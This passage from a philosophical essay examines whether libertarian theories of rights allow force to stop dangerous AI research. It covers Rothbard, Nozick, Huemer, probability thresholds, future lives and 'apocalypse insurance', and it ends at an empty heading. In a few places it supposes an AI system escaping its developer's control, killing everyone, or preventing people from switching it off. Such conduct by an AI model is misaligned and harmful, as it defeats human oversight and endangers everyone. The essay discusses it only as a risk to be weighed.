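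Some libertarians try to close this gap by treating dangerous technology as a threat in itself. Kinsella cites *The Universal Principles of Liberty*, which counts developing a device of mass destruction as a standing threat if it foreseeably endangers innocent people. The developer can rebut this by proving, to everyone affected or to a neutral arbiter, that safeguards remove any substantial risk. If the developer does not prove this, others may use proportionate force to remove the danger.

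Block had gone further in a 2000 paper with Matthew Block, which held that merely possessing a nuclear weapon anywhere on Earth is aggression. Fegley and Dominiak, in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, object that this view is no longer grounded in property rights and lets people decide what counts as aggression by saying that they feel threatened. Kinsella's rule is less vulnerable to this objection because it depends on foreseeable danger. Both rules would allow a ban without an exception, but they do so by widening the definition of aggression, and absolute rights will protect very little if that definition becomes wide enough.

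### A ban on dangerous AI research

Suppose an AI laboratory is about to run an experiment that will kill everyone. The owners sincerely believe it is safe and refuse to stop, and officials can prevent it only by closing the laboratory by force. If the owners are not aggressors, the five positions have these implications:

| Position | May officials close the laboratory? | What happens afterwards? |
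|---|---|---|
| Rothbard | They have no right to, even if closing it would be moral | The owners may resist by force, and may prosecute or pardon the officials |
| Borer | No, because the owners have refused | The owners may seek punishment if officials act anyway |
| Block | Yes | The public thanks the officials, who then accept punishment |
| Caplan | Yes, because the danger defeats the presumption | The officials have done nothing wrong |
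| Warren | No, because self-defence doesn't apply | The officials have violated the owners' rights |

If the experiment counts as aggression, all five can let officials stop it to defend everyone else. An absolutist who fears extinction therefore has a strong motive to classify AI developers as aggressors, although Rothbard himself opposed using force against activities that are merely risky.

Libertarians who accept the non-aggression principle can still draw this line in different places. In *A Tour Through Walter Block's Oeuvre*, Kinsella (2024) notes that Block wrote in favour of Covid lockdowns, but Kinsella sides with the anarchist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who disagreed with Block. A lockdown confines many people who are not infected and threaten nobody, so this dispute resembles the one over AI research.

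Writers at the Mises Institute, which promotes Rothbard's ideas, have mostly challenged the case for AI regulation on other grounds. Joshua Mawhorter denies that AI is an existential threat and calls it a tool that people can use for good or ill. In the title of his article, he asks whether the alarm is an excuse for cronyism. A libertarian who expects no catastrophe from AI doesn't need to decide whether to allow an exception for one.

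The anarchist article *We're Freaking Doomed without Freedom from State Rule* expects machines to become formidable, but it sees the danger in combining them with state power. It argues that AI could be one of history's great liberating tools if it is spread among many users and firms, but could be the most efficient instrument of tyranny ever devised if a government controls it. The article places the burden of proof on people who trust the state, because governments have a record of doing harm, while the harm anarchy would do is conjecture.

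The same reasoning would count against a research ban, since extinction by AI is also conjecture. But nobody would be left to record an extinction, so its absence from history is weak evidence that it won't happen. The worry about tyranny is a stronger objection. Even a libertarian who accepted a catastrophe exception would have good reason to oppose a ban that exempted government laboratories, because it would give the state the monopoly that the article warns about.

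## Does a mere chance of catastrophe count?

In the cases so far, people are certain to die unless someone acts. The mob will kill ten people, the Martians will destroy the Earth, and the laboratory's experiment will kill everyone. Officials who worry about AI face only a chance of disaster, and they can't be sure that closing a laboratory would prevent it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, principles that philosophers develop for cases with known outcomes are often hard to extend to uncertain ones.

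Officials may not know whether an act would wrong anyone, as when they can't tell whether a man is an attacker or a bystander. Or they may know that an act would infringe a right, but not whether it would avert a catastrophe. Most of the literature is about the first kind of uncertainty. A catastrophe exception needs a rule for the second, which raises many of the same problems.

### Absolute rights and uncertain wrongs

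In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith challenged absolutists, who hold that some kinds of act are always wrong, to say what we should do when an act has only some chance of being of such a kind.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2010) applies three answers to criminal trials. Suppose it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, courts must free everyone, because no verdict is certain. If only certainty of innocence rules it out, the constraint will almost never apply. The third answer sets a limit, so that courts may punish a defendant when the chance of innocence is below, say, 1 percent. But courts that convict enough people under this rule will almost certainly punish some innocent ones, and they will know this in advance.

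Jackson and Smith's best-known case shows how such a limit can lead to contradictory advice. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. Your moral theory says you should shoot a skier who is trying to kill people but may never shoot one who is endangering them unknowingly. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and each skier has a 6 percent chance of being innocent. Considering each skier separately, you may shoot him, but you may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 percent.

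Judging each shot separately doesn't seem to avoid this. If you could hit both skiers with a single bullet, that would be one act with an 11.6 percent risk, and it is hard to believe that you may kill the two men with two bullets but not with one.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* that the constraint depends on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces only a 6 percent chance of being wronged, so on their view you may shoot both, however many bullets you use. This view should appeal to libertarians, since it treats rights as belonging to separate persons and doesn't add up the risks to different people.

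Huemer objects that a limit on the risk to each person would permit terrible acts if the victims are chosen at random. Suppose a soldier fighting a just war can end it in either of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can destroy one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, each with a million innocent inhabitants. No inhabitant faces more than a 10 percent risk, so under a 10 percent limit he may destroy a city but may not shoot the brother.

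Absolutists have also had trouble explaining why the limit should be 10 percent instead of 5 or 20. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a limit from stochastic dominance, which rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise is the best possible outcome and breaking one is the worst. If the chance that you promised is 50 percent or more, painting dominates the game. At 49 percent it doesn't, because going to the game is then slightly more likely than painting to turn out at least as well as an enjoyable afternoon that wrongs nobody.

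This gives a limit of 50 percent in the simplest cases, which isn't arbitrary but seems far too high for serious wrongs. A judge should surely worry about a 49 percent chance that the defendant is innocent. Tarsney concedes this problem and allows for other principles that demand more caution.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the problem with the skiers arises for any theory that forbids acts whose risk exceeds a fixed limit. Such a theory will judge the same risks differently depending on whether we describe them one at a time or together. He thinks absolutists can avoid this by comparing each act with its alternatives, for example by forbidding any act that is more wrongful than it has to be. But if avoiding wrongs has strict priority over everything else, we may have to reduce even the smallest chance of a wrong, whatever we must sacrifice to do so.

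Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute constraints. If infringing a right for certain has a finite weight *W*, then a probability *p* of infringing it has weight *p* × *W*. For example, if killing an innocent person has the weight of 1,000 lives, a 6 percent chance of doing so has the weight of 60. The skiers then pose no puzzle, because two risks have twice the weight of one, however many bullets you use. Someone who accepts this is a threshold deontologist. Huemer lists Nozick among the absolutists but adds that Nozick comes close to retracting his absolutism in his footnote.

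### The discounting rule and the gate rule

If we can weigh uncertain wrongs by their probability, we can do the same for uncertain disasters. Two rules for a catastrophe exception seem worth considering:

- *The discounting rule*: Officials may infringe a right if the resulting reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the number of lives at stake, is at least *T*.
- *The gate rule*: Officials may infringe a right if the discounting rule permits it and the catastrophe would also have more than some minimum probability if they did nothing.

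Suppose 8 billion lives are at stake, *T* for closing a laboratory is one million lives, and the gate is 10 percent.

| Chance of extinction if officials do nothing | Chance if they close the laboratory | Expected lives saved | Discounting rule | Gate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 8 million | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | None | 8,000 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 20 percent | 19.9 percent | 8 million | Permitted | Permitted |

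Under the discounting rule, the smallest reduction in risk that justifies closing the laboratory is one in 8,000, which may seem too small. When officials remove a risk of one in 1,000 by closing it, they save 8 million lives on average, but in 999 cases out of 1,000 nobody would have died had it stayed open, and the owner loses his laboratory in every case. The gate rule protects him. It also fits Nozick's footnote, since removing a risk of one in 1,000 can hardly be called avoiding a "catastrophic moral horror".

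But the last row shows that the gate rule doesn't always protect people whose sacrifice would achieve little. That measure leaves almost all of the danger in place and passes only because the initial danger is so large. We could instead require that the measure itself reduce the probability by 10 percentage points. But then officials could do nothing about a threat with many small sources, however great the total danger, because closing any one source would make too little difference.

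One could also reject both rules and treat extinction as worse than any amount of lesser harm. Some defenders of the precautionary principle, the principle that we should guard against grave dangers even when they are uncertain, give catastrophes this kind of priority. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that such a view either allows cyclical choices, or paralyses us, or gives extreme importance to the smallest possible differences in value. Libertarians have a simpler objection. If any reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs every lesser harm, an official could justify infringing anyone's rights by imagining a way that doing so might help.

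### Future lives

The discounting rule comes close to the same result if we count people who haven't been born. In *The Case for Tyranny*, a blog post on whether dangerous technology could justify an intrusive state, Huemer (2020) supposes that humanity could survive for another million years, with an average population of 8 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years. That would make 100 trillion future lives (8 billion × 1 million ÷ 80). He stresses that these numbers are guesses.

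With 100 trillion lives at stake, removing a one-in-a-million risk saves 100 million expected lives, a hundred times the threshold of one million. The smallest reduction in risk that justifies closing the laboratory falls from one in 8,000 to one in 100 million. Almost any risk then passes the discounting rule. Officials could ban school chemistry lessons if they thought there was a one-in-100-million chance that a pupil would later make a doomsday weapon.

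The same reasoning could also forbid the ban, because one of those pupils might grow up to stop a plague. Measures against a danger sometimes increase it. *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of Australia, where many of the fiercest bushfires began as burns meant to reduce the hazard. Nobody can estimate such effects to within one part in 100 million, so officials applying the discounting rule would often have no idea which policy saves more expected lives.

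Philosophers call a view *fanatical* if it lets even the tiniest probability decide what we should do whenever enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standard ways to avoid this. We can ignore very small probabilities, as the gate rule does, or we can limit how much any outcome can count. But such a limit implies that saving a stranger's life can matter less because we have already saved many other people, which seems wrong. It can also make us too cautious. Once we are near the limit, a chance of saving some fixed number of people can count for more than a slightly smaller chance of saving any number, however large.

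A libertarian might instead dispute the figure of 100 trillion future lives. If humanity faces a 10 percent risk of extinction in every century, it will survive for about ten more centuries on average. At 10 billion lives per century, that is about 100 billion future lives, a thousandth of Huemer's figure. Removing a one-in-a-million risk today would then save only 100,000 lives in expectation, which is below the threshold. Huemer's figure therefore depends on the danger passing if we survive the near future.

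It's also unclear whether possible future people should count towards *T*. Extinction would kill everyone alive, but it would only prevent future people from being born. Floris (2026) argues that the rights of people in the distant future are less stringent than ours, though respecting them should still be a key moral priority. This makes sense for people who will exist. It is harder to see how someone who will never exist could have a right to be brought into existence, especially for a libertarian who thinks rights are mostly claims to be left alone.

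One could reply that extinction would still be an immense loss, whether or not it wrongs anyone who might have lived. In *Staking our future*, Mogensen (2019) discusses the Stakes Principle, the assumption that a large enough loss will make constraints insignificant. He thinks most of us accept this principle, but he argues that it is false, even if the value at stake in the distant future is astronomical. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend longtermism, the view that the long-term future should largely determine what we do now. But in a passage that Wilkinson quotes in *How to neglect the long term*, they limit their claim about what we ought to do to decisions in which "there are no serious side-constraints".

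So a libertarian who accepts the discounting rule has good reason to count only people who are alive or who will exist in any case. She can still believe that the loss of 100 trillion possible lives would be a tragedy, and give her own money to prevent it.

### Small risks that add up

The gate rule prevents fanaticism, but it has odd results if officials apply it to one act at a time. Suppose 100 laboratories each plan an experiment with an independent 1 percent chance of killing everyone. No experiment passes the 10 percent gate, so officials must respect every owner's rights and may not stop any of them, even though the chance that at least one experiment kills everyone is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

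Officials could apply the gate to the total risk from all the experiments. They may then start closing laboratories, but they must stop when ten are left, because the total risk is then about 9.6 percent, which is below the gate. Each of these ten is as dangerous as each of the 90 that officials closed, so an owner who lost his laboratory would be right to ask why he wasn't among the ten.

Whether officials may close a single laboratory also depends on how far ahead they look. If it runs one such experiment a year, the risk stays below the threshold over ten years but reaches about 10.5 percent over eleven. The answer can also depend on how officials describe the danger. If a technology has a 12 percent chance of killing everyone, and they divide this into a 4 percent chance of a plague, a 4 percent chance of a war and a 4 percent chance of something else, none of the three reaches the threshold.

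*Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses car travel to defend adding up risks. The danger of a single drive is tiny, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100. We can adopt a policy of always wearing a seatbelt instead of calculating whether to wear one on each journey. Officials might likewise adopt a policy for all experiments of a certain kind and ask whether the experiments' total risk meets the threshold.

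Adding up risks is less attractive when they come from different people. A driver who always wears a seatbelt bears the burden of his own policy, whereas the laboratory owner loses his rights because of what 99 strangers plan to do. Huemer makes a similar objection to adding up the risks of criminal trials. If jurors had to count the risks other juries had taken, each conviction would make the next one harder, until courts could hardly convict anyone. If each juror counted only the risks he had taken, members of the same jury would need different amounts of evidence.

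The discounting rule has a milder version of the problem. A measure that reduces the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 saves 800,000 lives in expectation, which is below *T*, so officials are not allowed to take it. Ten such measures together save 8 million, which is above *T*. A sliding threshold avoids this, because closing ten laboratories is ten times as serious as closing one and so must save ten times as many lives. But the problem returns if the threshold also has a floor.

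The most reasonable version of the gate rule applies to the total risk from a source of danger over a stated period. Lawmakers would have to choose the period, and cases near the threshold would still be hard, but officials could no longer overlook a 63 percent chance of extinction because it was made up of many small risks.

### Does the catastrophe have to be imminent?

People often say that we may use force only against an imminent threat. A catastrophe exception with the same condition would permit shooting open the Coke machine when nuclear war is minutes away, but not closing a laboratory whose work may become dangerous in ten years.

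Suppose a kidnapper has locked you in a cellar and will kill you on Friday, and your only chance to overpower him is on Monday. You surely may attack him then, even though the killing isn't imminent. Now suppose a boulder will hit you in two seconds and you can easily step aside. The danger is imminent, but you may not stop the boulder by pushing a stranger in front of it. In both cases what matters is whether force is necessary. Imminence is normally good evidence that it is, because a distant threat leaves time to persuade people, bargain or find a safer method.

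Imminence is poor evidence of whether action is needed when the last chance to act comes early. Huemer expects humanity to die from something that looks improbable in advance and can no longer be stopped once it looks imminent. An exception that required imminence would be useless against such a threat.

A libertarian might reply that a distant threat depends on choices that people haven't made yet. In Warren's example, the robbers who are meeting for pizza may still decide to go home. This is a good reason not to treat them as aggressors. But a catastrophe exception permits infringing the rights of people who aren't aggressors, so it can't depend on whether an attack has begun. The chance that people will change their minds does make the catastrophe less likely, but both rules already take that into account.

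Officials can also use the discounting rule to decide when to wait. They should compare closing the laboratory now with closing it in a year, if that will still be possible, rather than with never closing it. If waiting would add one in 10,000 to the chance of extinction, acting now would save only 800,000 more expected lives than acting later, so officials should wait and gather more evidence. If waiting would add one in 1,000, acting now would save 8 million more expected lives, and they may act. Lee-Stronach defends a similar condition for risky acts in general, on which only the less wrongful of two acts is permissible when they are equally good in other respects.

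Imminence may still be useful as a legal rule, because a court can more easily check whether an attack is minutes away than whether officials have run out of alternatives. But the rule would fail when a catastrophe gives no warning shortly before it happens. A law could instead require officials to show that they won't have a later chance to prevent the danger with less force.

### Whose estimate may justify coercion?

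Applying either rule requires a probability, and officials will often disagree about it with the people they want to coerce. Suppose the owners of a laboratory sincerely put the chance of disaster at one in a million, while officials put it at one in five. Both rules protect the owners if their own estimate is used, but neither does if the officials' estimate is used.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between what we ought to do given the facts, given our beliefs and given our evidence. It uses an example by Jackson about Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which. She ought to prescribe the drug that cures him given the facts, but drug A given her uncertainty, although she knows that drug A isn't the best one. Similarly, officials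 may be justified in closing a laboratory that would in fact have done no harm. They can't wait for the facts, which would become clear only after everyone was dead or the danger had passed.

If the officials' own beliefs were enough, a nervous government would have more power over its citizens than a calm one. And if Nozick is right that officials have only the rights that private people could give them, anyone who sincerely expected a disaster would also have the right to raid the laboratory. But if only the owners' beliefs counted, they could protect themselves from intervention by being recklessly optimistic. The probability should therefore be the one that the available evidence supports, whatever either side believes.

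This is still difficult to apply, because the evidence may support a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose reasonable estimates run from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Closing the laboratory would save between 80,000 and 800 million expected lives, and the threshold of one million lies inside this range. Allowing coercion whenever any estimate meets the threshold would let officials close the laboratory by finding one alarmed expert, while requiring every estimate to meet it would let the owners prevent closure by finding one sceptic.

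Caplan's presumption in favour of liberty suggests that officials should bear the burden of proving that the laboratory is too dangerous on most reasonable estimates, including some by people who have nothing to gain from closing it. One could object that wrongly closing a laboratory is less bad than wrongly leaving it open, because a closure can be reversed and extinction can't. This is a good argument for a short closure while experts examine the evidence, but a weaker one for a ban that lasts decades, which may end people's careers and delay cures.

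*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025) recommends a more deliberative way of deciding which risks are acceptable when people also disagree about moral principles. For a catastrophe exception, this might mean that officials must publish their evidence and answer the owners' objections before an independent court. Libertarians who accept Nozick's rule against unreliable methods of punishment have a reason to insist on this, because a developer could fairly object to losing his laboratory over an unreliable forecast.

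Such forecasts are also a better argument for the gate rule than the intuition that small risks don't matter. Suppose the real risk is one in 100,000. Under the discounting rule, an official who wants to close the laboratory only has to exaggerate it to one in 8,000, and few people could tell the difference. Under the gate rule, he has to persuade a court that the risk is more than one in ten. The gate is therefore easier to defend as a standard of proof for officials than as a principle about which risks matter.

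## Is an exception needed to stop AI developers?

A catastrophe exception permits force against people who have done nothing to lose their rights. Whether officials need one to stop an AI developer depends on whether building dangerous AI violates other people's rights or threatens to. If it does, stopping the developer is defence, and officials don't have to meet a catastrophe threshold. If it doesn't, the developer is innocent, and only an exception could justify closing his laboratory.

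Someone who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at your head will probably not kill you, but you may certainly stop him. Someone who flies a plane over your house also exposes you to a small chance of death, but you may not shoot him down. Libertarians have to decide which of the two an AI developer resembles, and the answer isn't obvious.

### Nozick on risky acts

Suppose your neighbour runs a machine on his own land that will probably never explode but would destroy the neighbourhood if it did. Nozick wants a theory that determines whether you may stop your neighbour. *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (Rabinowitz 1978) calls this a "non-aggressive risky act", since the neighbour isn't attacking anyone.

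Nozick asks how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself violates them. One answer is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid any act whose expected harm reaches a fixed limit. But defenders of natural rights usually hold that even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit can't be higher than a penny. If a death is as bad as losing $10 million, an act with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone reaches this limit, so hardly anyone would be allowed to drive. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way for the natural-rights tradition to draw the line.

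He lists three policies that a society might adopt towards a risky act:

1. Forbid it, and punish anyone who does it even if no harm results.
2. Allow it if the agent compensates the people he actually harms.
3. Allow it if the agent compensates everyone he exposes to the risk.

Nozick gives two main reasons for sometimes prohibiting an act rather than allowing it with compensation. Some injuries can't be compensated, so a rule that requires compensation in effect prohibits them. Other acts frighten people even when they know they will be paid. You may think a stranger lucky if you hear that he slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000, but if a man tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid. Other people who learn that the law allows this will be frightened too, and nobody will compensate them.

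Extinction is the clearest case of an injury that can't be compensated, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The argument from fear is less helpful, because it would let officials stop a harmless AI project that terrified the public but not a deadly one that nobody had heard of.

Nozick also discusses a manufacturer who wants to use an efficient process that might harm people living nearby. He thinks the neighbours may forbid the process without compensating the manufacturer for lost profits, since the manufacturer can earn a living in other ways. An AI developer is in much the same position, unless Nozick's conclusion about the manufacturer depends on how great the danger is.

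### Roulette wheels and arms races

In chapter 6, Nozick proposes a test that doesn't depend mainly on the size of the risk. He starts from the usual view that a country may not attack a neighbour merely for growing stronger, even if neutral experts see a 5 percent chance that the neighbour will attack within ten years. But if the neighbour is spinning a roulette wheel with a 2.5 percent chance of inflicting the damage of war, the country may act in self-defence, although the risk is only half as great.

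The difference is that a stronger neighbour will do harm only if it later decides to do wrong, whereas a wheel that is already spinning can do harm without any further decision. Nozick suggests that we may not prohibit an act that would lead to harm only if the agent later decided to do wrong, unless the act is a step in a plan to do that wrong. He leaves open exactly how strict this principle should be.

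On this test, the stage of an AI project matters. A developer who buys chips and hires engineers can still decide not to build anything dangerous. But if he starts a system that might escape his control and kill everyone, he has put others at risk, and officials may stop him even if he wishes nobody harm. They may also stop him earlier if he has announced that he will start the system, because buying the chips is then a planned step toward starting it.

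The developer might reply that any killing would result from the system's decisions rather than his own. Nozick denies that other people's decisions automatically remove responsibility from the person who started the process. If two people commit a murder together, a court may punish each of them in full, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. A machine's decision would hardly reduce the developer's responsibility more than a human accomplice's would.

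The test is less strict for people who only make wrongdoing easier for others. Nozick's example is someone who publishes the plans of bank alarm systems. Publishing them does no harm unless a reader decides to rob a bank. A researcher who publishes a method for training more capable AI systems could claim the same protection.

Nozick considers the objection that waiting until someone decides to do wrong may leave the defenders too weak to resist. He replies that they must still wait if the early stages commit nobody to any wrong. His reply is hard to accept for AI, because a system capable enough to be dangerous may also be capable enough to prevent anyone from switching it off. Gordon (2014), in *Rothbard on Self-Defense and War*, reports that the legal scholar Richard Epstein raised the same worry about foreign threats. Epstein warned that if a country acts only against direct threats,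 "it may be too late".

### Rothbard's overt act

In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, Rothbard argues that Nozick already allows far too much. Once officials may use force against people for "risky" activities, he writes, "the sky is then the limit". By this reasoning, he argues, a government could ban alcohol because drunk people commit more crimes and cause more accidents than sober ones, and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. It could imprison teenagers who belong to groups with high crime rates, and compensate them with playgrounds and healthy food. Rothbard adds that it could also force everyone to take vitamins, on the theory that people who lack them become irritable and commit crimes.

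Nozick's test rules out restraint in most of these examples. A drinker or a teenager will commit a crime only if he later decides to, so officials may not restrain him now. They could stop a drunk man who is already driving, because he may kill someone without making any further decision. But Nozick weakens this reply when he admits that he doesn't know whether preventive restraint differs, as a matter of justice, from other prohibitions that legal systems need.

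Rothbard's own test is stricter. He holds that force may be used only against a person who is directly engaged in an overt act of aggression. A threat can be such an act, but an article from the Mises Institute quotes him as requiring that it be "palpable, immediate, and direct". A robber who points a gun at you and demands your wallet meets this test before he touches you. When it is unclear whether someone is threatening anyone, Rothbard wants us to "bend over backwards" to require a direct and immediate threat.

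Years of AI research would clearly fail this test. Switching on a system that will kill everyone within the hour might pass it, although a developer, unlike Rothbard's robber, usually doesn't mean to threaten anyone. Rothbard would therefore let people defend themselves only at the last moment, if at all, and they might not know when that moment had come.

Rothbard also denies that we can measure most risks. He thinks a probability makes sense only for events that are random, alike and repeated many times, such as spins of a roulette wheel. Extinction can happen only once, so on this view nobody can say whether its probability is too high. But if a man is about to light the fuse of a bomb he designed himself, you may stop him even though nobody has statistics on bombs of that design. Rothbard's argument also means that a developer cannot defend his project by saying that the risk is low.

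Finally, Rothbard borrows Williamson Evers's idea of the "proper assumption of risk", which holds that each of us should bear the risks to our own body and property, and that nobody may force others to reduce those risks for him. Rothbard uses this against regulators, but people who fear AI could use it against developers, since a developer who risks eight billion lives isn't risking only his own. To answer them, Rothbard would have to explain why we may defend ourselves against a stranger's revolver but not against his dangerous experiment.

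### Warren's line

Warren shares Rothbard's worry and relies on his own distinction between starting a boundary crossing and making one more likely. He considers a reply on Nozick's behalf, that all self-defence responds to risk. When a burglar points a gun at you, the gun might be fake or unloaded, or its safety catch might be on. Warren agrees that you can't be certain, but he thinks you may defend yourself because the burglar has begun an aggressive action, not because the risk has reached some level. He refuses to define aggression by a probability threshold.

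Warren also distinguishes knowing that something is risky from not knowing how risky it is, and he objects that Nozick lets a protection agency use force in both cases. Officials usually don't know how risky AI is, so Warren would be especially suspicious of a ban based on their ignorance.

Warren's line is clear in the case of the burglar, but it gives strange results when we compare dangers. Suppose one man fires at you with a revolver that has 1,000 chambers and one bullet, while another runs an experiment that has a one-in-ten chance of killing you. The experiment is a hundred times as dangerous. Yet Warren's view permits you to stop the man with the revolver and might not permit you to stop the experimenter, who hasn't begun anything most people would call an attack. It is hard to see why being aimed at should matter so much to you.

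### Must libertarians forbid every risk?

A libertarian could classify AI development as a rights violation by holding that imposing any risk on people without their consent violates their rights. In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, Sobel (2012) explains why this goes too far. Many libertarians derive rights from self-ownership, the idea that each person owns his body as he might own a house. They also think these rights are equally strong whether an infringement does a lot of harm or very little. This lets them forbid the state to take even a little of your blood or money, no matter how little you would miss it.

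Sobel imagines a pollutant that comes from cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster factories. Its only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. Since it lands on your skin without your permission, it infringes your ownership of your body. If the size of the harm makes no difference, justifying this itch should require as much social good as justifying the taking of your spare kidney. Added up across everyone who itches, the infringements would rule out most industry and transport, and perhaps most uses of fire. The same reasoning would rule out flying, because each flight imposes a tiny risk on the people below.

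Some libertarians seem willing to accept part of this. Sobel quotes a 1970 article in which Rothbard says the remedy for air pollution is to forbid anyone to inject pollutants into the air, "Period". Rothbard therefore treats a little smoke as an invasion but allows someone to risk everyone's life as long as the threat isn't immediate. He can defend this by saying smoke reaches your lungs, whereas a risk may never affect you. But if the risk is extinction, acting only once the harm reaches people will protect nobody.

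Sobel thinks Nozick avoids a ban on all small risks by letting people cross boundaries if they compensate those affected. A boundary then marks how well off others must leave you, rather than what they may not do to you. Sobel recommends that defenders of self-ownership require more good to justify more serious infringements. A libertarian could then object to a 10 percent risk of extinction without objecting to flying planes. But she would have to weigh harms against benefits, which strict self-ownership was supposed to make unnecessary.

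### Apocalypse insurance

A libertarian could also charge for risks instead of banning them. Nozick asks whether you violate people's rights if you endanger them without enough money or insurance to pay for the harm you may do. He thinks that forbidding every uninsured risk would leave people little freedom, but that allowing them all would leave some people uncompensated for harm that others were free to risk.

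In November 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that letting people take large uninsured risks with other people's lives is a form of theft, because they keep any gains while others bear the losses. Liability insurance normally solves this problem. For example, if 100 people each have a 1 percent chance of doing damage worth ten times their wealth, they should expect one accident, and a common fund can cover it if each person pays in a tenth of their wealth.

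This doesn't work for extinction. An insurer would sell a developer a cheap policy against killing everyone, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore proposes "apocalypse insurance", under which developers pay everyone they endanger, in advance, for the risk. He thinks free-market principles require this, but he doesn't expect governments to adopt it and supports a shutdown instead.

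His proposal is close to the third policy on Nozick's list, and extinction gives a further reason to prefer this policy to the second. Nozick suggests that people could benefit from compensation for their own deaths if, while alive, they sold the right to collect it to a company that buys many such claims. But no company would pay for a claim that falls due only when everyone is dead, so compensation for extinction would have to be paid beforehand.

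One critic estimated the size of the bill, using a forecast by people with strong records in forecasting competitions that AI has a 0.38 percent chance of causing an apocalypse by 2100:

1. Value the world at 20 years of its total output. At about $100 trillion a year, this is $2,000 trillion.
2. Multiply by 0.38 percent to get the expected loss, which is $7.6 trillion.
3. Divide this into 77 equal yearly payments, up to 2100, to get about $99 billion a year.

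This comes to roughly $12 a year for each of 8 billion people. But the first step counts only lost output, which values a life at $250,000. At $10 million a life, the bill is about $4 trillion a year. If the risk is also 10 percent instead of 0.38 percent, the bill exceeds $100 trillion a year, roughly the world's entire output. Under the same method, anyone with a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year.

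It is therefore unclear whether apocalypse insurance would be a modest tax on AI companies or a complete ban. A market can't settle the question, because insurers have no past human extinctions from which to estimate the risk, and a company could reduce its bill by hiring optimistic forecasters. Soares also suggests that companies might pay with a share of the wealth their systems will create. A company that planned to keep 10 percent of that wealth could then promise to keep only 9 percent and continue its work without paying anything today.

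For a libertarian, paying someone to bear a risk makes it permissible only if that person accepts the payment. Someone with little money might accept a serious risk of death for $1 million, while someone with $50 million might refuse it at any price. Developers would need all eight billion people to accept, so a single refusal would stop them, and young children can't agree to anything. Apocalypse insurance therefore amounts to a ban if refusals count. Otherwise, it lets developers risk people's lives without their consent at a price that officials choose, which is the kind of forced exchange that libertarians usually object to.

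The proposal still supports the conclusion that a developer who endangers everyone without paying them or getting their consent can't easily claim to be engaged in ordinary free trade. But a libertarian needs to know how large the risk is to decide whether the developer owes people a few dollars or must stop altogether.

### Weapons that cannot spare the innocent

Some libertarians would ban certain weapons without calculating anything. Rothbard argues in *The Ethics of Liberty* that people can aim a rifle or a bow at criminals alone but can't do so with a nuclear bomb. Since any use of the bomb would kill innocent people, he condemns its existence. The libertarian blogger bionicmosquito (2013), who was influenced by Rothbard, likewise says that such weapons kill bystanders when used as directed.

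Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, turn this into a general rule that people may own a weapon if they could use it in self-defence where they are without violating the rights of third parties. They would therefore ban nuclear weapons on Earth, though the rule might allow them in empty space. Most anarchists think you may own a gun but not brandish it at strangers. Nicholas Weininger, an anarchist, suggests in a comment on Crooked Timber's *Dad's Nuke* (2004) that someone who owns a nuclear bomb can't help brandishing it at everyone nearby.

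A Mises Institute article discusses a challenge from the philosopher Christopher Freiman, who imagines that Bobby builds an atomic bomb from materials he legitimately owns. If owning the parts gave him a right to the finished weapon, as some defenders of gun rights assume, he could keep the bomb. Freiman concludes that we should settle gun control by costs and benefits instead of rights. A libertarian can reply that owning the parts doesn't entitle Bobby to assemble them into a threat. Likewise, buying chips honestly doesn't entitle an AI company to use them to build a system that threatens others.

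The argument extends less clearly to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. A nuclear bomb kills innocent people when it works as its designers intended, whereas a superintelligent system, like a nuclear reactor, would do so only if it malfunctioned or someone misused it. A developer could also use it to cure diseases without harming anyone, so it doesn't fail the test that Block and Block propose just because it is powerful.

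The comparison with weapons is better if nobody knows how to control the system, because a system that can't be controlled is like a weapon that can't be aimed. A developer who can't reliably determine what his system will do can't ensure that it spares the innocent, even when he uses it as directed. This would justify banning systems that nobody can control, but not ones whose developers can show that they are safe. The ban would have to end if researchers learned how to control the systems it covers.

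A ban on possession also comes late, because no one can possess a system until someone has built it. Fegley and Dominiak (2025), in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, argue that Block is mistaken to treat possession as an action. If they are right, someone who merely keeps a dangerous system in storage hasn't done anything that could count as aggression. The objection is weaker when a developer runs his system, since running it is clearly an action.

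### Whom would a ban affect?

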